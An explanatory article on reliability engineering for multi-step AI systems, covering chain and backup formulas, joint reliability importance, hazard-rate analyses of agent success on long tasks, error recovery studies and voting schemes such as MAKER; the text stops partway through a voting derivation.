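# Redundancy and complementarity in AI systems where every component must work

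## What makes a component essential or replaceable?

Many AI systems combine several parts: calls to a language model, software tools, agents (models that carry out a task over many steps on their own), checkers that review the result, and safety layers. Any of these is a component if its success or failure can be judged separately. All of them sometimes fail. Reliability engineering studies how often a system built from fallible components does its job, which depends as much on how the components are arranged as on how good they are. Adding a component that the system needs creates another way to fail, while adding one that can stand in for others gives the system another chance to succeed. A system has redundancy when more components can do a job than it would need if they all worked.

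### A chain of five steps

A pipeline that analyses data from a physics experiment might make five model calls in order: inspect the raw files, convert them to a usable format, clean the data, train a classifier to separate signal from background, and sort the events into categories. Each call might succeed on 90% of tasks, and a failure at any step would ruin the result.

The five steps come from a real system, described in *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues, 2025), in which language models wrote and debugged the code for each step of a Higgs boson measurement. The 90% is just a round number that other papers also use. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) uses it to show that a ten-step workflow would finish correctly about 35% of the time. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) uses it for an agent that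 makes four tool calls in a row, which gives about 66%.

Suppose a pipeline has five steps, and each succeeds on 90% of the tasks that reach it. Of 1,000 tasks, 900 get through the first step, 810 through the second, 729 through the third, 656 through the fourth and 590 through the last, so the whole pipeline succeeds 59% of the time.

A system in which every step is essential is a chain, or in engineers' language a series system. If the steps have reliabilities p₁ to pₙ and fail independently, the chain's reliability R is

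R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Under the product rule, if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces this rule to Eric Pieruschka, who was part of the German team behind the V-1 missile in the Second World War. Some engineers still call it Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser. The economist Michael Kremer later used the same multiplication in his O-ring model of production, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.

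A chain succeeds less often than its weakest step unless all the other steps are perfect. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues also ran a coarser, three-stage version of their workflow with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and scored each stage separately over 219 trials. The stages succeeded 58%, 88% and 74% of the time. Multiplying those rates gives a 38% success rate for a run that must pass all three. To raise the five-step pipeline's success rate from 59% to 90%, every step would have to succeed 97.9% of the time. Morris and colleagues calculate that with ten steps, each would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

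### Backups and votes

Now give the cleaning step a second model, also 90% reliable, and suppose the pipeline can use whichever answer is right. The step fails only when both models fail. If their failures are independent, that happens on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of tasks, so the step succeeds 99% of the time. The two models form a backup set (a parallel system, to engineers), and each is an alternative to the other. For a backup set one multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from one:

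R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The whole pipeline gains much less than the step does, rising from 59.0% to 65.0%, because the other four steps still have no backup.

A backup can also stay off until a working unit fails, which NIST's handbook page *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* calls the standby model. In an AI system, this means calling the second model only after the first has failed. If each model succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of success is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is again 99%, and this costs less than always calling both. Either way, the system needs a component to detect which answer is bad, and that component can also fail.

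Between the chain and the backup set lies the k-of-n system, which works when at least k of its n components work. A chain is n-of-n and a backup set is 1-of-n. Majority voting among three models is, at its simplest, 2-of-3. With equally reliable, independent components, one adds up the chances of every acceptable outcome:

R = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i components out of n. In a 2-of-3 system where each model is right 90% of the time, all three models are right on 72.9% of tasks. Exactly two are right on another 24.3%, because there are three ways to choose the one that fails, each with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1. At least two are therefore right on 97.2% of tasks.

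| Reliability of each of three components | One success is enough | Two successes needed | All three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 72.9% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 78.4% | 35.2% | 6.4% |

A 2-of-3 system, which goes with the majority, is more accurate than a single component only if the components are right more than half the time. If they are right less than half the time, the majority is wrong more often than a single component.

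Redundant groups can contain other redundant groups. NASA's *Binomial k out of n successes* describes a spacecraft that needs at least two of its four gyroscopes, each of which needs one of its two sensors. If each sensor works with probability 0.5255, each gyroscope works with probability 0.775, and the whole set works with probability 0.962. The reliability of an AI pipeline with a backup at one step and a vote at another can be calculated the same way, by finding the probability that each group works and then multiplying these probabilities, because every step in the chain must work.

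### What independence means

Every formula so far assumes that components fail independently. Two components fail independently on a set of tasks if learning that one has failed does not change the odds that the other has.

The chance that all five steps in a chain succeed always equals the chance that the first succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. Multiplying success rates from separate tests of each step instead assumes that those rates match the conditional chances. They can mislead even if every test gives the step a correct input, because tasks that get through the first four steps may be easier than average.

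Overlapping failures help a chain but hurt a backup set. If all five steps fail on exactly the same 10% of tasks, say because those tasks come with corrupt files, the chain succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 59% if the steps failed independently. If the two cleaning models fail on exactly the same tasks, the pair succeeds 90% of the time instead of 99%, and the second model adds nothing.

Nobody seems to think that AI components are fully independent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, gives the chain formula and the two-backup formula but warns that the independence they assume is often false, since components share models, data, infrastructure or policy. Two providers in the same region that run the same model on the same data may fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Morris and colleagues add that real workflows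 also have retries and people who step in, so the true rate can be higher or lower than the calculated one. The habit of assuming independence anyway is older than AI. Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi (2017), in *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature*, suspect that reliability researchers often do it for mathematical convenience. The assumption does provide a clear baseline for comparison with measurements.

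### Complements and substitutes

The standard measure of how much improving one component helps a system, which goes back to Birnbaum's work in the 1960s, is the rate at which the system's reliability rises as the component's does. In the five-step pipeline that rate is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, so raising the cleaning step's reliability by one percentage point raises the pipeline's by about two thirds of a point.

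That rate depends on the other components, and the way it depends on them is what separates parts that need each other from parts that replace each other. Two components are complements if each is worth more to the system when the other is more reliable. They are substitutes if each is worth less. The measure is joint reliability importance (JRI), the second cross-derivative of the system's reliability:

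JRI(i, j) = ∂²R / ∂pᵢ∂pⱼ

When components are independent, the derivative can be computed without calculus. It equals the increase in the system's reliability from i working rather than failing when j works, minus the corresponding increase when j has failed.

In a two-step chain, the system works only if both steps do, so the sum is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. In a pair of backups, the system works if either one does, so the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. These are the largest and smallest values possible with independent components. The interaction is weaker in larger groups because the result also depends on the other components. *Joint Structural Importance in Consecutive-k Systems* (Chang and Chen, 2007) gives pⁿ⁻² for any two steps of an n-step chain and −(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² for any two members of an n-member backup set. For two steps of the five-step pipeline, the value is +0.729. For two models in a backup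 set of three, it is only −0.1, because the system depends on those two only on the 10% of tasks where the third has failed.

Chang and Chen credit the idea to two independent sources, Hagstrom and the team of Hong and Lie. Hong and Lie (1993), in *Joint reliability-importance of two edges in an undirected network*, studied how pairs of links in a network interact in keeping its two ends connected. Eryilmaz and colleagues credit Hagstrom with the terms "substitutes" and "complements", and Armstrong with interpreting a positive sign as synergy and a negative one as diminishing returns. The usual definition counts a pair with a value of exactly zero as both substitutes and complements, but it is simpler to say that such a pair does not interact. Armstrong (1995), in *Joint Reliability-Importance of Components*, also dropped the assumption that components are independent. Covariance terms can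 then appear in the formula and the values become harder to calculate, but the signs keep their meaning. This matters for AI systems, where the signs are likely to be more trustworthy than the exact values.

One system can contain both relations. Take the pipeline with two models on the cleaning step and one on each of the other four:

| Pair of components | JRI | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The two cleaning models | −0.656 | Substitutes |
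| One cleaning model and the conversion step | +0.073 | Complements |
| The conversion step and the classifier step | +0.802 | Complements |

Before the pipeline had a second cleaning model, every pair of components had a joint reliability importance (JRI) of +0.729. Adding the backup cut the JRI of a cleaning model and the conversion step to a tenth of that, because each cleaning model now matters only when the other fails. It also raised the JRI between steps without backups, since a good conversion is now less likely to be wasted on a bad cleaning. More generally, Dewan and Jain prove in *Joint reliability importance of series-parallel systems* that when single steps and backup sets are connected in series and all components are independent, the JRI of two components is never negative unless both belong to the same backup set.

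In a 2-of-3 system, whether two models are substitutes or complements depends on the reliability of the third, p. If both of the two work, the system works. If only one does, the system works with probability p, and if neither does, it fails. The JRI is therefore 1 − p − p + 0 = 1 − 2p. When the third model works, the system needs only one of the other two, so they back each other up. When it fails, the system needs both, so they form a chain. The formula averages these two situations, weighted by their probabilities. If the third model is 90% reliable, the JRI is −0.8 and the first two are substitutes. At 50% they do not interact, and at 30% the JRI is +0.4 and they are complements, although neither of them has changed. *Joint reliability importance of k-out-of-n systems* (Hong, Koo and Lie, 2002) locates the point where the sign changes for k-of-n systems in general.

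Even among identical components, whether two are complements or substitutes can depend on their positions and reliability. Chang and Chen study systems of identical components arranged in a row, which fail only when a certain number of consecutive components fail. One example is a line of four relay stations where a signal can jump over one dead station but not two in a row. By their formulas, the first and second stations are substitutes, the first and third are complements, and the first and fourth do not interact. The middle two switch from complements to substitutes as the stations' reliability rises above one half.

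### Where the component sits

Whether a component is essential depends more on its place in the system than on what the component is. Reliability theory makes this exact. A cut set is a group of components whose failure brings the system down even if everything else works. A path set is a group whose success keeps the system working even if everything else fails. A component is essential if it is a cut set by itself. In the five-step chain, every step is a cut set, and the only path set is the whole chain. In a pair of backups, each model is a path set by itself, and the only cut set is both models together. Identifying these sets doesn't require knowing how reliable the components are, and Szajowski and Średnicka (2021), in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, describe measures of a component's structural importance for cases where that is unknown.

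For anyone thinking of adding a model to a system, the consequence is that the same model can help or hurt:

| Change to the five-step pipeline (every model 90% reliable) | Pipeline succeeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 59.0% |
| One more model, as a required sixth step | 53.1% |
| One more model, as an alternative for the cleaning step | 65.0% |
| Two more models for the cleaning step, at least two of the three must be right | 63.8% |
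| Two more models for the cleaning step, all three must be right | 47.8% |

Whether a new model is a required step or an alternative can matter more than its quality. Adding a required sixth step that works 99% of the time lowers the pipeline's reliability to 58.5%. Adding a second cleaning model that is right only half the time raises it to 62.3%, provided that its failures are independent of the first model's and the pipeline can tell a good answer from a bad one. Both conditions are hard to meet, so an alternative does not always raise reliability.

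Whether a component is essential also depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose a five-step pipeline produces correct results 59.0% of the time, and we add a reviewer as the sixth step that passes 90% of correct results and blocks 90% of wrong ones. Correct results now reach the user only 53.1% of the time, so the reviewer is one more essential step for someone who needs an answer. But wrong results reach the user 4.1% of the time, down from 41.0%. For someone who mainly fears a wrong answer, the reviewer is a backup, because a wrong answer gets through only if an earlier step fails and the reviewer misses the error.

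Alternative components can replace one another only in the job they share. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical. One agent finds the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another captures the page as images, and a third reads the hazard statements from the images. They assigned three different models to the reading job and had them vote. But if the first agent finds the wrong page, all three models read the wrong page, and voting cannot correct the error. For the same reason, the five-step pipeline could succeed at most 65.6% of the time, even if adding models to the last step stopped that step from ever failing.

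## Do AI systems with many steps fail as the product rule predicts?

If one failed step ruins an agent's result, as in the five-step pipeline, each added step should cut its success rate by the same fraction. Agents that work for dozens or hundreds of steps can be used to test this prediction, and so far they fit it only loosely. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, but researchers disagree about whether it falls faster or more slowly than the product rule implies. They disagree partly because they compare tasks of unequal difficulty, and partly because agents repair some errors before any harm is done.

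### A half-life for AI agents

In a chain of n steps that each succeed with probability p, the product rule gives a success rate of pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find how many steps a model can take before its success rate drops to some level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step is 90% reliable, a chain's chance of success falls to 50% after 6.6 steps. At 99% reliability this takes 69 steps, and at 99.9% it takes 693. A small improvement on a one-step test can therefore matter a great deal on a long task.

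Real tasks rarely come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures length instead by the time a person would need. Suppose that in each minute of such work an agent has the same small chance λ of failing, provided it has not failed already. Statisticians call λ the hazard rate. Cut a task of t minutes into m equal pieces, and each piece succeeds with probability of about 1 − λt/m. All of them must succeed, so the whole task succeeds with probability (1 − λt/m)ᵐ. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches

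S(t) = e^(−λt)

The success rate halves each time the task gets longer by the agent's half-life, which is ln(2)/λ minutes. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

Ord compared this curve with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR had run agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and estimated the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. If the hazard rate is constant, its 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times as long, which is 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, a difference within the margin of error. Across the models, the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number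 instead of two.

The same formula suggests that high reliability is still far off. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is about a seventieth of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, or 51 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human results fit the curve less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would predict about 6% success on twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better than agents at repairing failed subtasks. Ord also noted that the human data mix people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

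### The 2026 revision

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate falls if k is below 1, rises if k is above 1, and stays constant if k is 1, which gives Ord's original curve. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout the task, but their k had hardly changed.

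The difference matters most far from the 50% horizon. These are the success rates the three values of k imply for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour:

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower k raises the success rate on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. At k = 0.6, this agent's 99% horizon, the task length at which it is 99% reliable, falls from 52 seconds to about 3. The 3 seconds is only a rough estimate, because METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, but considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

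### Easy tasks and hard tasks on one curve

A more basic problem with inferring a declining hazard rate from these curves is that the four-hour tasks in METR's data are different tasks from the one-hour tasks, rather than longer versions of them. Some tasks are harder per minute than others.

Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a constant 10% chance of failing in each hour of work on easy tasks, and a constant 50% chance on hard tasks.

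| Task length | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81.0% | 25.0% | 53.0% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 72.9% | 12.5% | 42.7% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 65.6% | 6.3% | 35.9% | 16% |

In the pooled results, the agent's apparent failure rate falls by almost half as it works because the hard tasks drop out first. By four hours, 91% of the successes are on easy tasks. The agent itself has not changed, so the falling rate does not show that it becomes safer.

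*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that, under a standard model of tasks with unequal difficulty, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 across tasks could come from tasks whose own k is 0.6 or any higher number. The hazard rate within each task could therefore be falling, constant or rising, and more data of the same kind would not show which. Ord had warned of this problem, less precisely, in a footnote in 2025.

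Running the same task twice helps distinguish a declining hazard rate from a mix of easy and hard tasks. In the example above, the chance that two independent runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 0.9² for an easy task and 0.5² for a hard one, which averages 53%. Single runs of two-hour tasks have the same success rate, because with a constant hazard rate, doing a task twice is as risky as doing one twice as long. Suppose instead that all tasks were equally hard and the hazard rate declined. Two runs of a one-hour task would both succeed 0.7² = 49% of the time, which matches the success rate of single runs of tasks about 2.3 hours long. If the matching single-run task is more than twice as long as the repeated task, this therefore points to a declining hazard rate, and if it is less than twice as long, to a rising one.

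Zhao applied a version of this test to two releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. None of the estimates used as formal evidence clearly pointed to a declining hazard rate. In the older release, the 95% intervals for the five strongest models, including o3 and GPT-5, lay entirely on the side of a rising hazard rate. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest models fell on that side in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people rather than estimated how long they would take.

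Faults in shared infrastructure can make two runs fail together, which biases the test towards a rising hazard rate, so Zhao's results for the older release rely on pairs of runs started at different times. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if the estimates are right, they may only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Researchers would need to run an agent repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task to distinguish this from the agent becoming less reliable as it works. For now, the evidence for declining hazard rates looks weak, and there is at best suggestive evidence for rising ones.

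### Two reports of faster decay

Two 2026 studies claim that agents do worse than a constant failure rate predicts. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3) on four kinds of artificial task with a controlled number of steps. The tasks differ mainly in length, which avoids much of the mixing problem. Geometric decay, the pattern the product rule predicts, fitted 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task better than a straight line or a sudden drop did.

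The cliffs are easiest to see in a task where the agent follows a hidden trail, using a tool call at each hop to find out where the next one leads. If decay were geometric, the success rate at 16 hops would be the square of the rate at 8 hops. A selection of the models gives a mixed picture:

| Model | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops | Geometric prediction for 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
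| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% | 2% |

The success rates of the three largest models fall much faster than the product rule predicts, and GPT-4o-mini's does the same between 4 and 8 hops. Qwen2.5-7B's rate collapses at 4 hops, then improves on longer trails. All the rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 87% to 13%. One possible cause is that agents issued commands the test software could not read, which happened in 21% of runs across the study and more often in longer ones.

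Mittal also projects that agents with an average step reliability of 0.61 would complete 42% of eight-step tasks, whereas the product rule gives 0.61⁸, or 2%. The 42% might come from projecting each model separately and averaging the results, which would be another case of the mixing effect, but the paper does not describe the calculation that way.

The second study, *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), tested ten open models on 396 more realistic tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Average success on a single attempt fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. *Beyond pass@1* concludes that reliability falls faster than geometrically. Its main example is Qwen3 30B, which solved 75.8% of the short tasks. Treating a long task as four short ones gives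 a predicted success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the observed rate was 22%.

The same calculation for all ten models gives the opposite result. Eight of them had a higher success rate on long tasks than the predicted rate, which is the fourth power of their success rate on short tasks. Mistral Small 3.2, for instance, solved 73.7% of short tasks, so its predicted rate on long tasks was 29.5%, but it solved 62.6%. On medium tasks, which are counted as two short ones, six models did worse than predicted and four did better. On the longest tasks, which take a person two hours or more, average success was 52.1%, slightly higher than on the next-longest tasks.

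The predictions also depend on guesses about how many steps each task needs. Khanal and colleagues report that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task that takes as long needs 15 to 25. As tasks got longer, scores barely changed on document tasks but fell by half on software tasks. The study shows that longer tasks are usually harder for agents, especially in software, but it does not establish that scores decay faster than geometrically.

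### Correlated errors do not shorten a chain

Khanal and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for faster decay. They argue that if mistakes at different steps tend to occur together, the chance of completing a long task becomes exponentially worse than if the steps failed independently.

This argument is wrong if each step is as reliable as before. In the five-step pipeline, having all the steps fail on the same tasks raised the success rate from 59% to 90%. Positive correlation does make the number of failed steps vary more from run to run, but that means more runs with no failures as well as more runs with many. Since a single failure is enough to make a run fail, a chain succeeds more often when the same number of failures is concentrated in fewer runs.

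Correlation between steps can also do only limited harm, because the chance that at least one step fails can never exceed the sum of the steps' failure rates. For ten steps that each fail 1% of the time, that sum is 10%. The chance is already 9.6% if the steps fail independently, and it drops to 1% if they always fail together.

The paper seems to refer to a different effect, in which an early error makes later steps less reliable. Suppose the first step succeeds 90% of the time, and the second succeeds 90% of the time after a success but only 50% after a failure. The second step's average reliability drops to 86%, but the chain still succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, because the second step only gets worse in runs that have already failed. Multiplying the steps' average reliabilities gives 0.9 × 0.86 ≈ 77%, which is too low.

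When a single error is fatal, steps after the first error cannot affect the success rate. An agent that persists in its mistakes therefore succeeds as often as the product rule predicts, and one that recovers from them succeeds more often. An agent does worse than a rule based on the first step's reliability only if it becomes less reliable before its first error. Mittal finds that average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, but this average includes steps taken after an error, so it cannot separate a decline before the first error from a decline after it.

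Sinha and colleagues did separate them. They had models keep a running total. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added that number to the total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong.

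The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, even with no wrong answers in the history. Length alone therefore made them less reliable, which can make a chain's success rate fall faster than geometrically. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect when the history had no errors, but their accuracy at turn 100 dropped when it contained more. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the history helped models that do not reason first. In Mittal's study, however, shortening the history made success fall faster with length, possibly because the agents lost information they still needed.

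### Errors that agents repair

On real tasks, many errors are not fatal. An agent that misspells a file name gets an error message and tries again. A step is essential only if its error is neither caught nor reversed in time. If a step succeeds with probability p, an error gets caught with probability c, and a caught error gets repaired with probability r, the step's effective reliability is

p + (1 − p) × c × r

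In the five-step pipeline, where p is 0.9, catching 90% of errors and repairing 90% of those would raise each step's success rate to 98.1% and the whole pipeline's from 59% to 91%. Recovery acts like a backup inside the step, since the step fails only if both the first attempt and the recovery fail.

Agents already depend heavily on recovering from errors. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by seven models on tasks in a computer terminal. The agents succeeded in 34% of the runs, and in 71% of those successful runs they recovered from at least one error. If every error had been fatal, the success rate would have been about 10%.

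In failed runs, the decisive error came early, typically at step 7 of 27. A constant hazard rate would also put most first errors early in a run, with a median around step 10, so this is weaker evidence of a declining rate than it looks. After the decisive error, the median agent had one step left to recover, but the first visible sign of trouble typically appeared around step 16. In one run, a command to enter the project's folder failed silently at step 2. The agent built an entire website in the wrong place and got its first error message at step 23.

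Agents received error signals in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But they responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones. Some of this gap may arise because the first signal in a failed run often came too late, and some because successful runs may have involved easier tasks, where the right response to an error is more obvious.

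Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured how often agents recovered from their first mistake in 2,518 runs. Agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When they did notice, it was usually because of an error message. They caught the mistake on their own in about one run in seven.

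Recovery depended heavily on the kind of work. In software engineering, agents solved the task 72% of the time after a first mistake. They didn't notice the mistake on their own in 76% of cases, but failing tests revealed it. In general computer use, agents noticed their mistakes more often but went on to solve only 19% of tasks, because they had less feedback to help them find and confirm a fix.

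Rahman and colleagues provide enough numbers for a rough comparison with the product rule. In software engineering, a correct step was followed by a wrong one 3.0% of the time, and the average run had 28 steps. If every mistake were fatal, about 43% of such runs would succeed. If agents recover from 72% of first mistakes, about 84% would. For computer use, with a 5.3% error rate and 33 steps, recovery raises the predicted success rate from 17% to only 32%. These predictions are somewhat optimistic because they assume that every run without a mistake succeeds, but about 43% of the failed runs had no single mistake that the annotators could identify as the turning point.

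Mistakes also tended to follow one another. After a wrong step, the next step was wrong 40% of the time in software engineering, 14 times as often as after a correct step, and 58% of the time in computer use, 11 times as often. Harder tasks would produce some of this clustering even if no mistake caused another, just as they distort the success curves. But the share of mistakes that were new, rather than consequences of earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. This and the experiment on running totals make it likely that early errors cause some later ones and make recovery harder.

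An agent that notices an error can still fail if it keeps the false belief behind it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Because the sample excludes runs that were successfully repaired, it cannot give a recovery rate. It does suggest why repairs fail. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem returned in another form.

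This also limits how much an agent can gain by going back and trying again. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and the agent would have carried it into the next attempt.

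## Should alternatives be added at each step or to the whole chain?

An agent that retries acts as its own backup, and it can repeat one step or restart the whole task. A designer with extra model calls available has the same choice. In the five-step pipeline, where every model is 90% reliable, five extra models could form a second complete pipeline, or each could back up one step of the first.

| Arrangement | Models | Success rate |
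|---|---|---|
| One pipeline | 5 | 59.0% |
| One pipeline with a backup for one step | 6 | 65.0% |
| Two whole pipelines | 10 | 83.2% |
| Three whole pipelines | 15 | 93.1% |
| One pipeline with a backup for every step | 10 | 95.1% |

These figures apply if failures are independent and the system always picks a right answer when it has one. In that case, ten models arranged as alternatives at each step do better than fifteen arranged as three whole pipelines.

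### Why backups at each step do better

Suppose the first pipeline fails only at the cleaning step and the second fails only at the sorting step. If they run separately, both fail. If the system can switch between them after each step, it can use the second pipeline to clean the data and the first to sort the events, and the task succeeds.

Duplicating every component of a system is at least as reliable as duplicating the whole system, provided that a working component never does harm. Reliability engineers call this general result the Barlow–Proschan principle, and *Some Redundancy Results for Continuum Structure Functions* (Griffith, 1997) states it in this form. The proof starts with two separate copies of the system, at least one of which works. If we instead pair their corresponding components, so that each position works when either of its two components does, every position that worked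 in the working copy still works, and others may too. Since extra working components do no harm, the paired system also works. It sometimes works even when both separate copies would fail.

This argument does not require failures to be independent. *Barlow and Proschan principle for coherent systems* (You and Li, 2025) proves the result for components whose failures are related in any way, provided that rearranging the components does not change that relation. But the advantage disappears if both models at each step always fail on the same tasks.

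How much the choice matters depends on the length of the chain. For c copies of a chain with n equally reliable, independent steps, the formulas in Udwadia's *A Note on the Reliability of Redundant Systems* (1981) reduce to

whole chains: 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᶜ

every step: (1 − (1 − p)ᶜ)ⁿ

If a chain has fifty steps and each is 90% reliable, the whole chain succeeds 0.5% of the time. Adding a second whole chain raises this only to 1.0%, because a second attempt can at best double a small chance of success. Adding a backup at every step instead raises it to 60.5%.

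Repeated sampling from a language model has the same weakness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight models 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics problems and counted a run as successful only if it solved both. One run may solve the first problem and another the second, without either solving the pair. On average, the models solved 8.2% of pairs in a single run and 33.3% at least once in 128 runs (32 for the smallest model). If every model had an 8.2% chance on every pair, even 32 independent runs would have reached about 94%. Some pairs must have been far harder for the models than others, and repeating the whole attempt helped little with those.

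The alternative is to check each intermediate result, keep it if it passes and retry it if it doesn't. Liu and colleagues show that retries help when the check rejects an answer, but not when it accepts a wrong one. To guarantee a 95% chance of getting a million steps right, when later steps cannot repair an error, no more than about one in 20 million accepted answers may be wrong. Choosing between answers has to be extremely reliable because a system with backups at every step does it a million times, while one with two whole chains does it once.

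### Splitting a task into single moves

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, mostly at Cognizant AI Lab, tried to get that reliability from voting. Their system, MAKER, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), adds redundancy at the smallest step they could define. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

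MAKER gives each move to a separate model call. Each call receives the current position, the previous move and a strategy with two rules: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; if it did, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The model returns one move and the resulting position, and both go to the next call. No call includes the reasoning behind earlier moves, so a long history cannot distract the model.

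For each move, MAKER samples answers from the same model until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

MAKER also discards any answer that is badly formatted or exceeds a length limit, and samples another. In early experiments, models tended to write overly long, badly formatted answers when their reasoning had gone wrong. Repairing the format would therefore often have kept votes based on faulty reasoning.

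### How a small lead makes a step reliable

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. This is the worst case for voting, because wrong answers are less likely to outvote the right one when votes for them are split.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k. If w of the votes are wrong, then w + k are right, and the sequence has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now reverse every vote. The wrong answer wins by k, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first probability is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second, whatever w is. Since every sequence that the right answer wins has a mirror image that it loses, the overall odds of the right answer winning are also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. This makes the chance of getting one step right

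1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of getting all s steps right

R = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

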